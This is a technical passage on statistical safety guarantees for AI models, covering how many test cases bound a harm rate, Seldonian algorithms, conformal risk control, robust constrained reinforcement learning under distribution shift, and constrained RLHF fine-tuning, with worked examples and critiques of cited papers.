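Convergence theorems for a final policy rely on conditions that a developer can rarely check for a large network, but a test of the finished model does not. The developer freezes one model, draws new prompts from the same source as those it will receive in use, and counts the harmful answers. The resulting bound on the rate of harmful answers holds even if the duality gap was not zero or training did not converge.

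### How many cases a test needs

Let R be the frozen model's true harm rate and $\hat R$ its rate on n independent test prompts. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any score between 0 and 1, gives

$$\Pr(R\ge\hat R+t)\le e^{-2nt^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2t^2}$$

cases are enough for a margin of t with confidence 1 − δ. For t = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, n is about 15,000. The PACC bound gave 10¹⁰ for the same margin and a VC dimension of a million. The probability here ranges only over the draw of the test prompts and the model's answers to them.

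A margin of 0.01 is as large as the assistant's 1% limit, and reducing it to 0.001 with Hoeffding's inequality takes 1.5 million cases. For yes-or-no outcomes, the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound is much tighter at low rates. If 30 of 15,000 answers are harmful, or 0.2%, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 1.2% on the true rate, which is too high to establish the 1% limit. The exact bound is 0.27%, which is low enough.

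If no answer is harmful, the exact bound is easy to derive. A model with harm rate p gives n harmless answers in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n.$$

A developer therefore needs about 3,000 cases without a failure to establish a failure rate below 0.1%, and about 3 million to establish one below one in a million. With a single failure in n cases, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7/n. Even a model with a true rate of 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without a failure.

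*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this bound to public safety benchmarks. If a model gives no harmful responses to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of adversarial requests, the bound on its harm rate is 0.57%. The largest of the eight benchmarks compared has 2,100 prompts, which lowers the bound to 0.14%.

These numbers hold only if the cases are independent, but benchmarks often include many variants of one template. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their outcomes, 3,000 prompts provide about as much information as 880 independent ones. Kaur also warns against counting each message in an adaptive attack as a separate trial, so an expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial.

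Measuring a tiny rate precisely takes even more data than bounding it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about 10 million samples. They reduced the number of model runs by up to a factor of 156 on maths problems built from templates with interchangeable names and numbers. Failures clustered on a few inputs (for one model and problem, 82% involved the fraction 2/7), so their method samples such inputs more often and reweights the results. Reweighting requires knowing how likely each input is, which is easy for a template but not for real users' prompts.

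### Choosing among checkpoints

Developers usually test several checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training, and keep the best one that passes. Suppose a checkpoint passes if it produces no harmful outputs on 3,000 test prompts, and 20 checkpoints all have a true harm rate of 0.1%. Each has about a 5% chance of passing, so if their results were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passes.

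Testing each of k checkpoints at level δ/k corrects for this. The chance of wrongly passing any of them is at most k × δ/k = δ, even if they all answer the same prompts. With 20 checkpoints, the required number of cases doubles. Hoeffding's margin of 0.01 then requires 30,000 cases, and a rate of 0.1% requires 6,000 clean cases. With 1,000 checkpoints, the required number is 3.3 times the original.

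The correction fails if the developer studies the failures, retrains the model to fix them, and tests it on the same prompts again. In the extreme case, the new model refuses only those prompts and passes with no failures, whatever its harm rate on other prompts. Counting the retrained model as one more checkpoint doesn't help. Different failures would have led to a different model, so the correction must cover all the models that could have resulted, which is many more than were tested. Reusing the prompts is safe if the developer sets k in advance, learns only that a model failed, and stops at the first pass, because the sequence of candidates then doesn't depend on which prompts caused the failures.

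### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, made a guarantee of this kind part of the definition of a learning algorithm. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, and presented the framework in *Science* in 2019 as *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. A typical Seldonian algorithm works as follows:

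1. It splits the data into two parts.
2. In candidate selection, it uses the first part to train a model that is likely to pass the test.
3. In the safety test, it uses the second part to compute an upper confidence bound on the model's violation.
4. It returns the model if the bound is at most zero, and otherwise returns "no solution found".

The guarantee is

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le0\big)\ge1-\delta,$$

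where D is the data, a(D) is what the algorithm returns, and g is its violation. The probability ranges over data sets. If many developers each collected their own data and ran the algorithm, at most a share δ of them would be expected to get a model that violates the constraint. "No solution found" counts as safe.

Thomas and colleagues predicted the grades of 43,303 university students from nine entrance exams. Standard methods favoured men over women by about 0.3 grade points on a four-point scale, according to the project page at UMass. The Seldonian versions kept the difference in average prediction error within 0.05 with approximately 95% probability. The researchers also ran 200 simulated trials of insulin dosing for a person with diabetes. The Seldonian algorithm never returned a policy that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, while a standard algorithm often did. Since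 none of the 200 trials failed, the failure rate in that simulation is below about 1.5% by the zero-failure bound.

δ does not limit the share of approved models that are unsafe. Suppose one candidate in ten is feasible and passes the test 80% of the time, while the other nine violate the constraint and pass 5% of the time. Then 36% of the models that pass are infeasible. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) reports simulations of a similar test for programs that check a language model's reasoning. In one setting the test passed 56% of the time, and a pass was wrong with probability 0.003. In another it passed only twice in 20,000 draws and was wrong both times, which still satisfies the guarantee. A developer who expects most candidates to be infeasible should therefore use a much smaller δ.

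### Learn Then Test and conformal risk control

A developer can also leave the trained model unchanged and adjust a setting around it. For example, a filter could replace an answer with a refusal when the answer's harm score is too high, and the developer could adjust the filter's strictness. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) tests a list of such settings on separate calibration data. A setting passes if the test rejects the hypothesis that its expected loss, or risk, exceeds a limit α. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration data, every setting that passes has risk at most α, so the developer can use the same data to choose the most helpful of them.

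Dividing δ by the number of settings works but can make each test stricter than necessary. If the developer orders the settings in advance, for instance from the strictest filter to the loosest, each test can use the full δ as long as testing stops at the first failure. An infeasible setting can pass only if the first infeasible one passes, which happens with probability at most δ. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) combines this procedure with the exact binomial bound to decide which inputs a simpler model can handle.

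In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated an image classifier that could reject unfamiliar images and returned a set of possible labels for the rest. It was allowed to reject at most 5% of ordinary images and to omit the correct label at most 1% of the time. With 8,000 calibration images, one version of the method exceeded a limit in 10% of the random data splits, which equals the share permitted by the setting δ = 10%.

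Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee that requires less slack. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the least strict setting for which

$$\frac{n\hat R(\lambda)+B}{n+1}\le\alpha,$$

where B is the largest possible loss. This treats the next case as if it were the worst possible. With n = 1,000, B = 1 and α = 0.1, the measured loss can be as high as 0.0991. A Hoeffding test of a single setting at δ = 0.1 would require about 0.066.

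The guarantee is that the expected loss on the next case is at most α. This expectation is an average over both the calibration data and the next case, so some calibrations can produce a setting that exceeds the limit. In an experiment on finding polyps in medical images, the limit on the average share of missed polyp pixels was 10%. Over 1,000 random splits, the mean was 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about 45% of the splits exceeded 10%, although part of the variation comes from having only 781 evaluation images. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes high-probability guarantees as more conservative but better at protecting against the worst outcomes. For a developer who calibrates once and then deploys, that protection matters more than a guarantee about the average over many possible calibrations.

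Conformal risk control also requires that a stricter setting never increase the loss on any case. A refusal filter meets this condition if a refusal always counts as harmless. If the condition fails, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its upper bound, B. Two papers from 2026, *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, extend the theory to losses that don't meet the condition. Learn Then Test doesn't require it.

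### High-confidence constraints for language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the Seldonian design to Safe RLHF. During candidate selection, they constrain the average cost score plus a multiple of its standard deviation, which makes the model more likely to pass the safety test. The test then computes

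$$\bar C+t_{1-\delta,m-1}\frac{s}{\sqrt m},$$

where $\bar C$ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the cost scores on m held-out prompts, and the factor t comes from Student's t-distribution. Their theorem bounds the probability of returning a model whose expected cost exceeds the threshold. The probability ranges over the data used for training and testing, with the cost model taken as given.

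The theorem assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, an approximation that can be very poor when high costs are rare. Suppose a model's cost is 10,000 on one prompt in 5,000 and −1 on all others. Its expected cost is about 1, above a threshold of 0. But a test with 4,000 prompts has a 45% chance of missing every costly prompt. All scores are then −1, the standard deviation is zero, and the model passes. The test therefore wrongly passes the model 45% of the time, instead of the promised 10%. Scores from a cost model are unlikely to be this extreme. Chittepu and colleagues also give a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid without normality but needs a known range for the scores. In this example, that version would add about 170 to the mean, so the model would fail the test.

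The printed algorithm also compares the average cost with 0, regardless of the chosen threshold τ. For a stricter threshold, such as −4, the test must subtract τ from each score for the theorem to apply.

In their main check of the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran the method 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with δ = 0.1 and 1,000 training examples per run. Every candidate passed the safety test, and none was unsafe on a large held-out data set. If the runs were independent, 30 runs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 9.5%, just under the 10% the guarantee allows. But the runs used resampled versions of the same data, so the evidence is somewhat weaker. They also tested five thresholds on a model with 3 billion parameters, with one run each. The new method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

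### Testing a policy on another policy's data

A test of an agent may itself be dangerous, since a bad insulin policy can harm the patient during the trial. Off-policy evaluation estimates the new policy's cost from episodes that an older policy μ has already produced. The standard method, importance sampling, weights each episode of H steps by

$$\prod_{t=1}^H\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

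which measures how much likelier its actions are under the new policy π. The weighted average is correct in expectation if μ sometimes takes every action that π might take, but its variance can grow exponentially with H.

Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions by a coin flip at each step and the new one always takes the first. If an episode has $H$ steps, only one old episode in $2^H$ matches the new policy, and its weight is $2^H$. That is one episode in 1,024 for ten steps and about one in 10³⁰ for 100. Smaller differences between the policies also compound over long episodes. If the new policy takes the first action 60% of the time, the variance of the weight is $1.04^H-1$, which is about 50 for 100 steps and 300 million for 500.

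The sample size that Hoeffding's inequality gives for the safety test grows with the square of the range of the values being averaged. With episode costs between 0 and 1, a margin of 0.01 requires 15,000 episodes when the developer can run the new policy. In the coin-flip example with ten steps, the same margin requires about 16 billion old episodes.

*Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the exponential growth can persist in two common refinements: weighting each step's reward only by the actions up to that step, and dividing by the total weight. The method in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) instead weights individual state-action pairs by how often each policy visits them. This avoids the long product, but the developer must estimate the visit ratios, usually without knowing the transition probabilities. *Understanding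 the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) shows that this approach doesn't always reduce the variance for finite episodes, and gives conditions under which it does.

A developer testing a chat assistant on single prompts can avoid the problem by generating new answers and scoring them offline. Whole conversations are harder to test this way because the user's next message depends on the assistant's last answer.

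### Limits of a valid test

A bound for prompts from one source implies nothing about prompts from another unless some assumption connects the two. Kaur compared two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Real attacks may resemble the benchmarks more closely than these queries do, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check.

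Rare severe events are also difficult to exclude. Even after 3,000 episodes without such an event, its probability could still be 0.1% per episode. If its cost is a million, it adds 1,000 to the expected cost per episode, forty times the earlier budget of 25. With costs between 0 and a million, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.5 trillion episodes to estimate the expected cost to within 1.

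Testing more cases does not correct errors in the scorer. If the scorer detects 80% of harmful answers and raises no false alarms, a 0.1% bound on the measured rate of harmful answers becomes a 0.125% bound on the true rate. This correction requires knowing the detection rate for this model's answers, and training against a cost model can produce harmful answers that the cost model misses. If the scorer misses one kind of harm entirely, a test that finds no harmful answers on 3 million prompts still gives no bound on how often that kind of harm occurs.

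## When deployment differs from training

When the users, tools or surroundings change after a model passes its test, the test's bound still applies only if the developer can limit the size or kind of change.

### How far a small change can move a cost

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For any cost c between 0 and 1,

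$$\big|\mathbb E_Q[c]-\mathbb E_P[c]\big|\le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

If the assistant's harm rate is 1% on the training distribution and the distance to the deployment distribution is 0.05, the rate in deployment can be as high as 6%. This happens if 5% of the traffic moves from prompts that the model answers harmlessly to prompts that it always answers harmfully. This shift adds five points however low the original rate was, so it matters most when the limit is strict. A model with a true rate of 0.2% is guaranteed to stay within a 1% limit only if the distance is at most 0.008.

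A limit on probability ratios works better for rare harms. If no prompt becomes more than twice as likely as in training, a 1% harm rate can rise to at most 2%. A constraint on conditional value at risk (CVaR) gives this kind of protection, because CVaR at 5% is the highest mean cost under any distribution that makes each case at most 20 times as likely as in training. But the protection doesn't cover deployments that include prompts with zero probability in training.

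In a CMDP, changes can accumulate over time. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and in every state the distribution of the next state changes by at most β in total variation. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, bounds the change in a policy's expected discounted cost:

$$\big|V_Q^\pi-V_P^\pi\big|\le\frac{\gamma\beta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For γ = 0.99 and β = 0.001, the bound is 9.9 on a scale of 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the exact worst case:

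$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\beta)},$$

which is 9.0 for the same numbers. Their proof tracks how much probability the two state distributions still share, which is at least $(1-\beta)^t$ after t steps. The older proof adds a fresh error of β at every step, even after the errors exceed the whole probability. For β = 0.05 it gives a meaningless bound of 495, while the exact one is 83.

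An example with two states reaches the worst case. In training, the agent always stays in a harmless state. In deployment, it has a 0.001 probability at each step of moving to a state that costs 1 per step and has no exit. The expected cost rises from 0 to 9.0, nine times the threshold of 1 that corresponded to a 1% rate of harmful replies. If the agent had a 10% chance per step of returning to the harmless state, the cost would rise to only 0.9. A developer who knows β but not whether the agent can recover has to plan for 9.0. Training to a limit just under 16 would be enough to meet a threshold of 25, but no training limit can guarantee a threshold of 1, because even a training cost of 0 can rise to 9.0.

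### Inputs, dynamics, adversaries and feedback

These bounds treat all changes of the same size alike, but deployment can differ from training for several reasons.

In the simplest case, the mix of prompts changes, but each prompt is as likely to get a harmful answer as before. The first bound applies directly, and a developer who knows the new mix can calculate the new rate of harmful answers by reweighting the test results.

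New dynamics change what follows an action, for example when a robot's joints wear out or a website that an agent uses changes its forms. The agent may then reach states that its training hardly covered, and errors can compound as in the simulation lemma.

Adversarial users look for failures after they have seen the model. If they make up 1% of the traffic and always succeed, a 1% harm rate among other users becomes 1.99% overall. That overall rate may look tolerable even though every conversation with an adversary ends in harm, and a single success may be all the adversary needs. Even with pointwise constraints, which seem better suited to this problem, PACC learning lets a model violate the constraints on a set of inputs with total probability up to ε, and adversaries search for those inputs.

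The deployed system can also cause the change. A lender's decisions affect who applies next year, and people who come to trust an assistant may ask it riskier questions. The deployment distribution then depends on the model, so data collected under an old model may not describe what happens under a new one. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) extends the Seldonian approach to the later effects of a classifier's predictions on people. Its algorithm uses historical data to test whether a new classifier meets a limit on these effects. The data must include what happened to people after earlier decisions, and the relationship between decisions and outcomes must still hold.

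### Robust constraints

A robust constraint must hold for every model of the environment in an uncertainty set $\mathcal U$:

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal U}V_{c,P}^{\pi}\le b.$$

If the true dynamics lie in $\mathcal U$, a policy that meets this constraint is feasible in deployment. The usual objective is to maximize the worst-case reward over the same set.

Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* that even approximating one policy's worst-case cost is NP-hard without further structure on the set of possible environments. Most work therefore assumes a rectangular set, in which the worst case can be chosen separately for each state and action. Dynamic programming can then find the worst case efficiently, but the set may contain implausible combinations. For example, if the only unknown is how slippery a road is, a rectangular set also includes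 environments in which each stretch of road is slippery in whatever way hurts the agent most.

### A two-state example with a duality gap

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, by Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), gives a counterexample in which robust constraints create a duality gap even though the uncertainty set is rectangular.

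In the paper's example, an agent starts at home, where each step earns a reward of 1. It can stay, or it can try to visit a second state, where each step earns one point toward a requirement. After a visit, it always returns home. An attempt succeeds with probability q, and the developer knows only that q is between 0.25 and 0.75. The discount factor is 0.5. The agent must earn at least b points in expectation for every possible q.

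Let x be the probability that the agent attempts a visit when it is at home. More successful visits mean less time at home, so the worst case for the reward is q = 0.75, while the worst case for the points is q = 0.25:

$$\text{worst-case reward}=\frac{16}{8+3x},\qquad \text{worst-case points}=\frac{2x}{8+x}.$$

Ma and colleagues set b = 1, but the worst-case points are at most 2/9, the value at x = 1. Their formula for the best policy has the agent attempt a visit with a probability of 8. They report a gap of 21/22, with the constrained optimum above the dual value, which is impossible in a maximization problem.

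The example works with b = 0.1. The requirement then means that x must be at least 8/19, and the best feasible policy has a worst-case reward of 19/11, or about 1.727. The Lagrangian is

$$L(x,\lambda)=\frac{16}{8+3x}+\lambda\Big(\frac{2x}{8+x}-0.1\Big).$$

For every λ, it is largest at x = 0 or x = 1. The larger of these two values is smallest at λ = 27/11, where both equal 193/110, or about 1.755. The duality gap is therefore 3/110, or about 0.027, which is small but confirms the theorem.

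At the optimal multiplier, only two policies maximize the Lagrangian: x = 0, which earns no points, and x = 1, which earns more than twice the required number. The best policy does not maximize it, although it would in an ordinary CMDP.

### Why different worst cases break the linear structure

The proof for ordinary CMDPs averages the occupancy measures of two policies to find a single policy whose reward and cost are exactly the averages of theirs. But here the reward and the cost come from different environments, and the same policy has a different occupancy measure in each.

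Consider the policies x = 0 and x = 1. To earn the average of their worst-case points, the agent needs x = 8/17, or about 0.471. To earn the average of their worst-case rewards, it needs x = 8/19, or about 0.421. No single policy achieves both. The best reward for a requirement of b points is

$$\frac{2-b}{1+b},$$

which is convex in b, whereas the duality proof needs a concave function. If q were known, the reward and the points would always add up to 2, so the best reward would be 2 − b and there would be no gap.

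In *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) restore strong duality by allowing mixture policies, which pick a policy at random for each episode. They define a mixture's robust value as the average of its policies' separate worst-case values, weighted by the probability of picking each policy. This value is linear in those probabilities, so the duality gap is zero if some mixture satisfies the constraints with a margin (Slater's condition).

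In the two-state example, the mixture uses x = 0 in 55% of episodes and x = 1 in 45%. On average, it earns 0.45 × 2/9 = 0.1 points and a reward of 193/110, exactly the dual value. The definition is also cautious, because it lets the environment choose a different q for each policy. But the agent earns no points in 55% of episodes, so the mixture has the same drawback as other mixture policies. Ma and colleagues object that the mixture solves a different problem from the one the classical duality theorem addresses.

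The problem is still hard to solve after duality is restored. For each multiplier, Zhang and colleagues' method must find the best policy for a sum of worst-case values. They prove that no standard dynamic-programming update, which picks the best action in each state separately, can do this in general.

They do solve one special case, in which each transition follows the training model with probability 1 − β and otherwise can lead to any state. They also assume a fail state that the agent never leaves and that gives neither reward nor progress toward any requirement. The worst case is then always a jump to the fail state, so for a fixed multiplier the robust problem becomes an ordinary one with discount factor γ(1 − β) instead of γ.

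The researchers tested this on a simulated racing car with limits on driving slowly and driving near the edge of the track. They trained policies with discount factors of 0.95, 0.925 and 0.90, where 0.95 corresponds to no robustness. They then changed the car's power, inertia, brakes and steering, and evaluated every policy at 0.95. The policies trained with the smaller factors met the constraints under more of these changes. This supports the method for moderate mechanical changes, but the researchers chose the changes themselves.

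### Training without multipliers

Ma and colleagues avoid the dual problem with a method called Rectified Robust Policy Optimization, or RRPO. In each round, it estimates the policy's worst-case reward and its worst-case value for each constraint, and then does one of three things:

- If the policy violates a constraint by more than a tolerance δ, RRPO improves that constraint's worst-case value.
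- If the constraints hold but the reward is more than δ below the target, RRPO improves the reward.
- If everything is within tolerance, RRPO saves the policy and sets its reward as the new target.

The algorithm returns a saved policy, so the guarantee applies to a single policy rather than a mixture. After T rounds, the expected loss of reward is of order $1/\sqrt T+c$, and the constraint violation is at most δ, which is of the same order. Here c is the diameter of the uncertainty set, the largest total variation distance between two of its models at any state and action. The theorem also requires that the worst-case values are estimated accurately and that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum probability under its worst-case dynamics.

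The first version of the theorem had no term in c. Discussion during the paper's open review revealed that the proof used an inequality that fails when a certain quantity is negative. Ma and colleagues thank Arnob Ghosh and Toshinori Kitamura for comments that helped them correct the error.

The correction matters because more training cannot remove the new error. In the proof, the tolerance δ has to exceed

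$$\frac{2\ell c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where ℓ measures how strongly a change in the dynamics affects which states the agent visits. For γ = 0.99, c = 0.001 and ℓ = 1, this is 20 on a scale of 100. By the simulation lemma, a policy that meets the constraint in just one model of the set exceeds it by at most 9.0 in any other. With these numbers, the RRPO theorem is therefore weaker than the guarantee for ordinary constrained training that ignores the uncertainty. Ma and colleagues themselves acknowledge that an algorithm for ordinary CMDPs should have the same kind of bound.

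The case for RRPO therefore rests on its experiments. In a grid world, the agent could take a short path past obstacles or a longer, safer one. The agent's moves always succeeded in training, but it sometimes slipped in the test. RRPO learned the safer path, while a similar method without robustness learned the short one. In a task where a car has to climb a hill without exceeding a speed limit, the researchers raised gravity from 0.0025 to 0.003, and RRPO violated the limit much less than the non-robust method. On a simulated running robot with an energy limit, RRPO earned more reward than a robust primal-dual method. These are small simulations, and they don't show how large a violation could be in an environment the researchers didn't try.

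### The epigraph method and its erratum

*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) uses another method to avoid the Lagrangian. It first shows that gradient steps on the Lagrangian can get stuck, even with only two possible environments. The objective may have its worst case in one environment and the constraint in the other, and the two gradients can then cancel at a policy that is far from optimal.

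Their epigraph method treats the objective as one more constraint. With the objective written as a cost $J_0$, it guesses a target y and looks for a policy that minimizes the largest excess,

$$\max\{J_0(\pi)-y,\;J_1(\pi)-b_1,\dots,J_m(\pi)-b_m\},$$

where every J is a worst-case cost. If the smallest possible excess is positive, the target is too ambitious and the method raises it. Otherwise it lowers the target. Each gradient step uses only the quantity with the largest excess, so gradients are never added together. The original paper stated that about 1/ε⁴ evaluations were enough to come within ε of the optimum, with each violation at most ε.

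The paper now opens with an erratum that withdraws this result. The proof replaced a set of gradients with all their weighted averages, which can include zero even when the set does not, as with −1 and 1. The search over targets remains valid, but the method needs the smallest possible excess for each target, and gradient steps may not find it.

Kitamura and colleagues (2026) give an example with two possible environments, where one policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505 and another has 0.1. Every small change to the first policy makes it worse, so gradient descent that starts there with small steps never leaves.

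They also prove that deciding whether any policy meets several robust constraints is NP-hard, even for a rectangular set, and so is finding an approximately optimal policy. Changing the algorithm therefore cannot fix the problem in general. A single robust constraint is easier, because dynamic programming can find the lowest worst-case cost for a rectangular set, and the developer can compare that cost with the threshold. The hardness result suggests that the leftover error in the RRPO theorem is not just a weakness of the proof, because an efficient method that always removed it would solve an NP-hard problem.

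Gradient descent does work if each policy has only one worst-case transition model, or if one worst-case model gives the highest future cost for every state and action. Adding a penalty can make the worst-case model unique, but it also changes the problem. In experiments with five constraints, the epigraph method quickly found feasible policies with low cost in all three types of randomly generated problem, while Lagrangian methods failed to find feasible policies in some of the types. The epigraph method may still be useful in practice if the developer checks each returned policy's worst-case costs.

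### Guarantees for changes in who uses the system

A guarantee can be much stronger when the developer knows what kind of change to expect. Giguere and colleagues (2022) developed Shifty, a Seldonian algorithm for demographic shift, in which the proportions of groups change. According to *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022), the developer supplies either the exact proportions in deployment or an interval for each. The safety test then bounds the classifier's unfairness for those proportions instead of the training proportions.

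The same idea can be applied to the assistant's harm rate. Suppose 0.5% of the answers to group A are harmful and 5% of those to group B, and B makes up 10% of users. The overall rate is 0.95%, just within the limit. If B's share could grow to 30%, the rate could reach

$$0.7\times0.5\%+0.3\times5\%=1.85\%.$$

The general bound for a total variation distance of 0.2 would allow almost 21%. The lower figure depends on people within each group behaving as before and on having enough test data from group B, whose results now count three times as much. *Input-agnostic Certified Group Fairness via Gaussian Parameter Smoothing* (2022) criticizes the requirement to know the proportions, or intervals for them, as a limit on where Shifty can be used.

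*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) measures the change in distribution by a distance instead of by group shares. It bounds how much a classifier's unfairness can grow when that distance is limited. In its example, classifiers that predict income in US states can become both less accurate and less fair when they are trained on data from 2014 and used on data from 2018.

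*Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (2022) bounds a model's loss on distributions that satisfy a fairness condition and lie within a chosen distance of the training distribution. If the training data are very unfair, there may be no such distribution within that distance, and the method gives no certificate. A developer can choose a larger distance, but the bound must then cover more distributions.

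### Who supplies the uncertainty set

All these results take the set of possible changes as an input. Part of that set can be estimated from data. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) motivates uncertainty sets by the statistical error in transition probabilities estimated from a finite sample. Narrowing such a set can take many samples. With 20 possible next states, a standard concentration bound requires about 8 million samples of a single state-action pair to reach a total variation error of 0.001 with 95% confidence. The set also covers only errors about the environment that produced the data, not later changes to that environment.

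Someone has to judge what later changes are plausible. An engineer may know the range of friction or battery wear that a robot will encounter. But a chat assistant's state is the whole conversation so far, and nobody can specify a plausible range for every possible next message. A limit on the share of adversarial users or on the proportions of known groups is easier to state, but it covers fewer changes.

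Choosing a very large set by default is risky because it can make a requirement infeasible. In the two-state example, an agent that knows q = 0.5 can earn up to 0.4 points, but if it knows only that q is between 0.25 and 0.75, it can guarantee only 2/9. A requirement of 0.3 is therefore feasible when q is known to be 0.5, but not when it must hold for every q in that range. If q could be zero, no positive requirement would be feasible.

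Some descriptions of change are easier to check after deployment than others. If 10% of 10,000 randomly chosen users belong to group B, the group's true share is probably within 0.6 percentage points of 10%. It is harder to establish whether group B still asks the same kinds of questions. Total variation distance is even harder to estimate, because two samples of long prompts from the same source may have hardly any prompts in common.

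A developer can test an uncertainty set by training a classifier to tell deployment prompts from training prompts. If the classifier is right 60% of the time on new, balanced data, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least about 0.2, so a set that assumes a distance of at most 0.05 is too small. If the classifier does no better than chance, the set may still be too small, because a better classifier might find a difference.

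The developer could instead score a random sample of real conversations and estimate the harm rate directly. This requires no uncertainty set, but it detects a violation only after users have experienced it, and the result applies only to the period sampled.

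## Constrained fine-tuning of language models

Language models are a hard case for all these guarantees because they have billions of parameters and receive an open-ended range of prompts. Their fine-tuning has one mathematical advantage because it penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model. This penalty removes the ties between equally good policies that make ordinary CMDPs difficult, but only if training can choose any distribution over answers, and a network's weights limit which distributions it can represent.

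### The problem and its exact solution

*Safe RLHF* treats a whole answer y to a prompt x as a single decision. With a reward model r, a cost model c and a threshold τ, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E[c(x,y)]\le\tau.$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually the model before this training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new answer probabilities are from the old ones, and β sets the weight of the penalty on that distance.

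Safe RLHF trains a cost model on comparisons of answers and on labels that mark each answer as harmful or harmless. A score of c corresponds to an estimated harm probability of $1/(1+e^{-c})$, which is 50% at 0 and about 4.7% at −3. The paper first states a stricter goal, that no answer should score above 0, but replaces it with a limit on the average score because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that every answer meets the goal. The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the second and third. A model can average −3 and still give harmful answers much more than 4.7% of the time. For example, if harmless answers score −10 and harmful ones score 10, the average is −3 when 35% of answers are harmful.

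For a fixed multiplier λ, the best distribution over answers has a closed form:

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y))/\beta}}{Z_\lambda(x)},$$

where $Z_\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms in this formula and substitute for $r-\lambda c$. For each prompt, the penalized objective becomes

$$\mathbb E_\pi[r-\lambda c]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\ln Z_\lambda(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_\lambda).$$

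The last divergence is zero if π equals $\pi_\lambda$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi_\lambda$ is the only maximizer. The dual function and its derivatives follow directly:

$$D(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb E_x[\ln Z_\lambda(x)]+\lambda\tau,\qquad D'(\lambda)=\tau-\mathbb E_{\pi_\lambda}[c],\qquad D''(\lambda)=\tfrac1\beta\,\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(c)\big].$$

The dual function D is smooth and convex, with one variable per constraint. If its minimum is at a positive λ, the slope there is zero, so $\pi_\lambda$ meets the threshold exactly. If the minimum is at λ = 0, $\pi_\lambda$ meets the threshold without any penalty. Solving the dual problem therefore gives a feasible and optimal policy, which it does not always do for CMDPs.

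Li and colleagues add a KL penalty with β = 0.05 to the earlier one-state problem, using a reference model that already takes the risky action exactly 30% of the time. As with the entropy bonus, the right multiplier now gives the right policy, but the multiplier has to be accurate when the penalty is weak.

### From distributions to network weights

A network cannot represent every distribution over answers. By the identity above, the best network for a given λ is the one with the smallest average divergence from $\pi_\lambda$. Several networks may be equally close but have different costs, so ties are possible again. The objective is also nonconvex in the weights, so training may not find a closest network.

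If scores lie between −B and B, and a network's average divergence from the optimal $\pi_\lambda$ is at most κ, Pinsker's inequality limits the network's constraint violation to $B\sqrt{2\kappa}$. With B = 10 and κ = 0.01, this limit is 1.4, which is large for a threshold of −3. To calculate κ, the developer would also need $Z_\lambda$, a sum over every possible answer.

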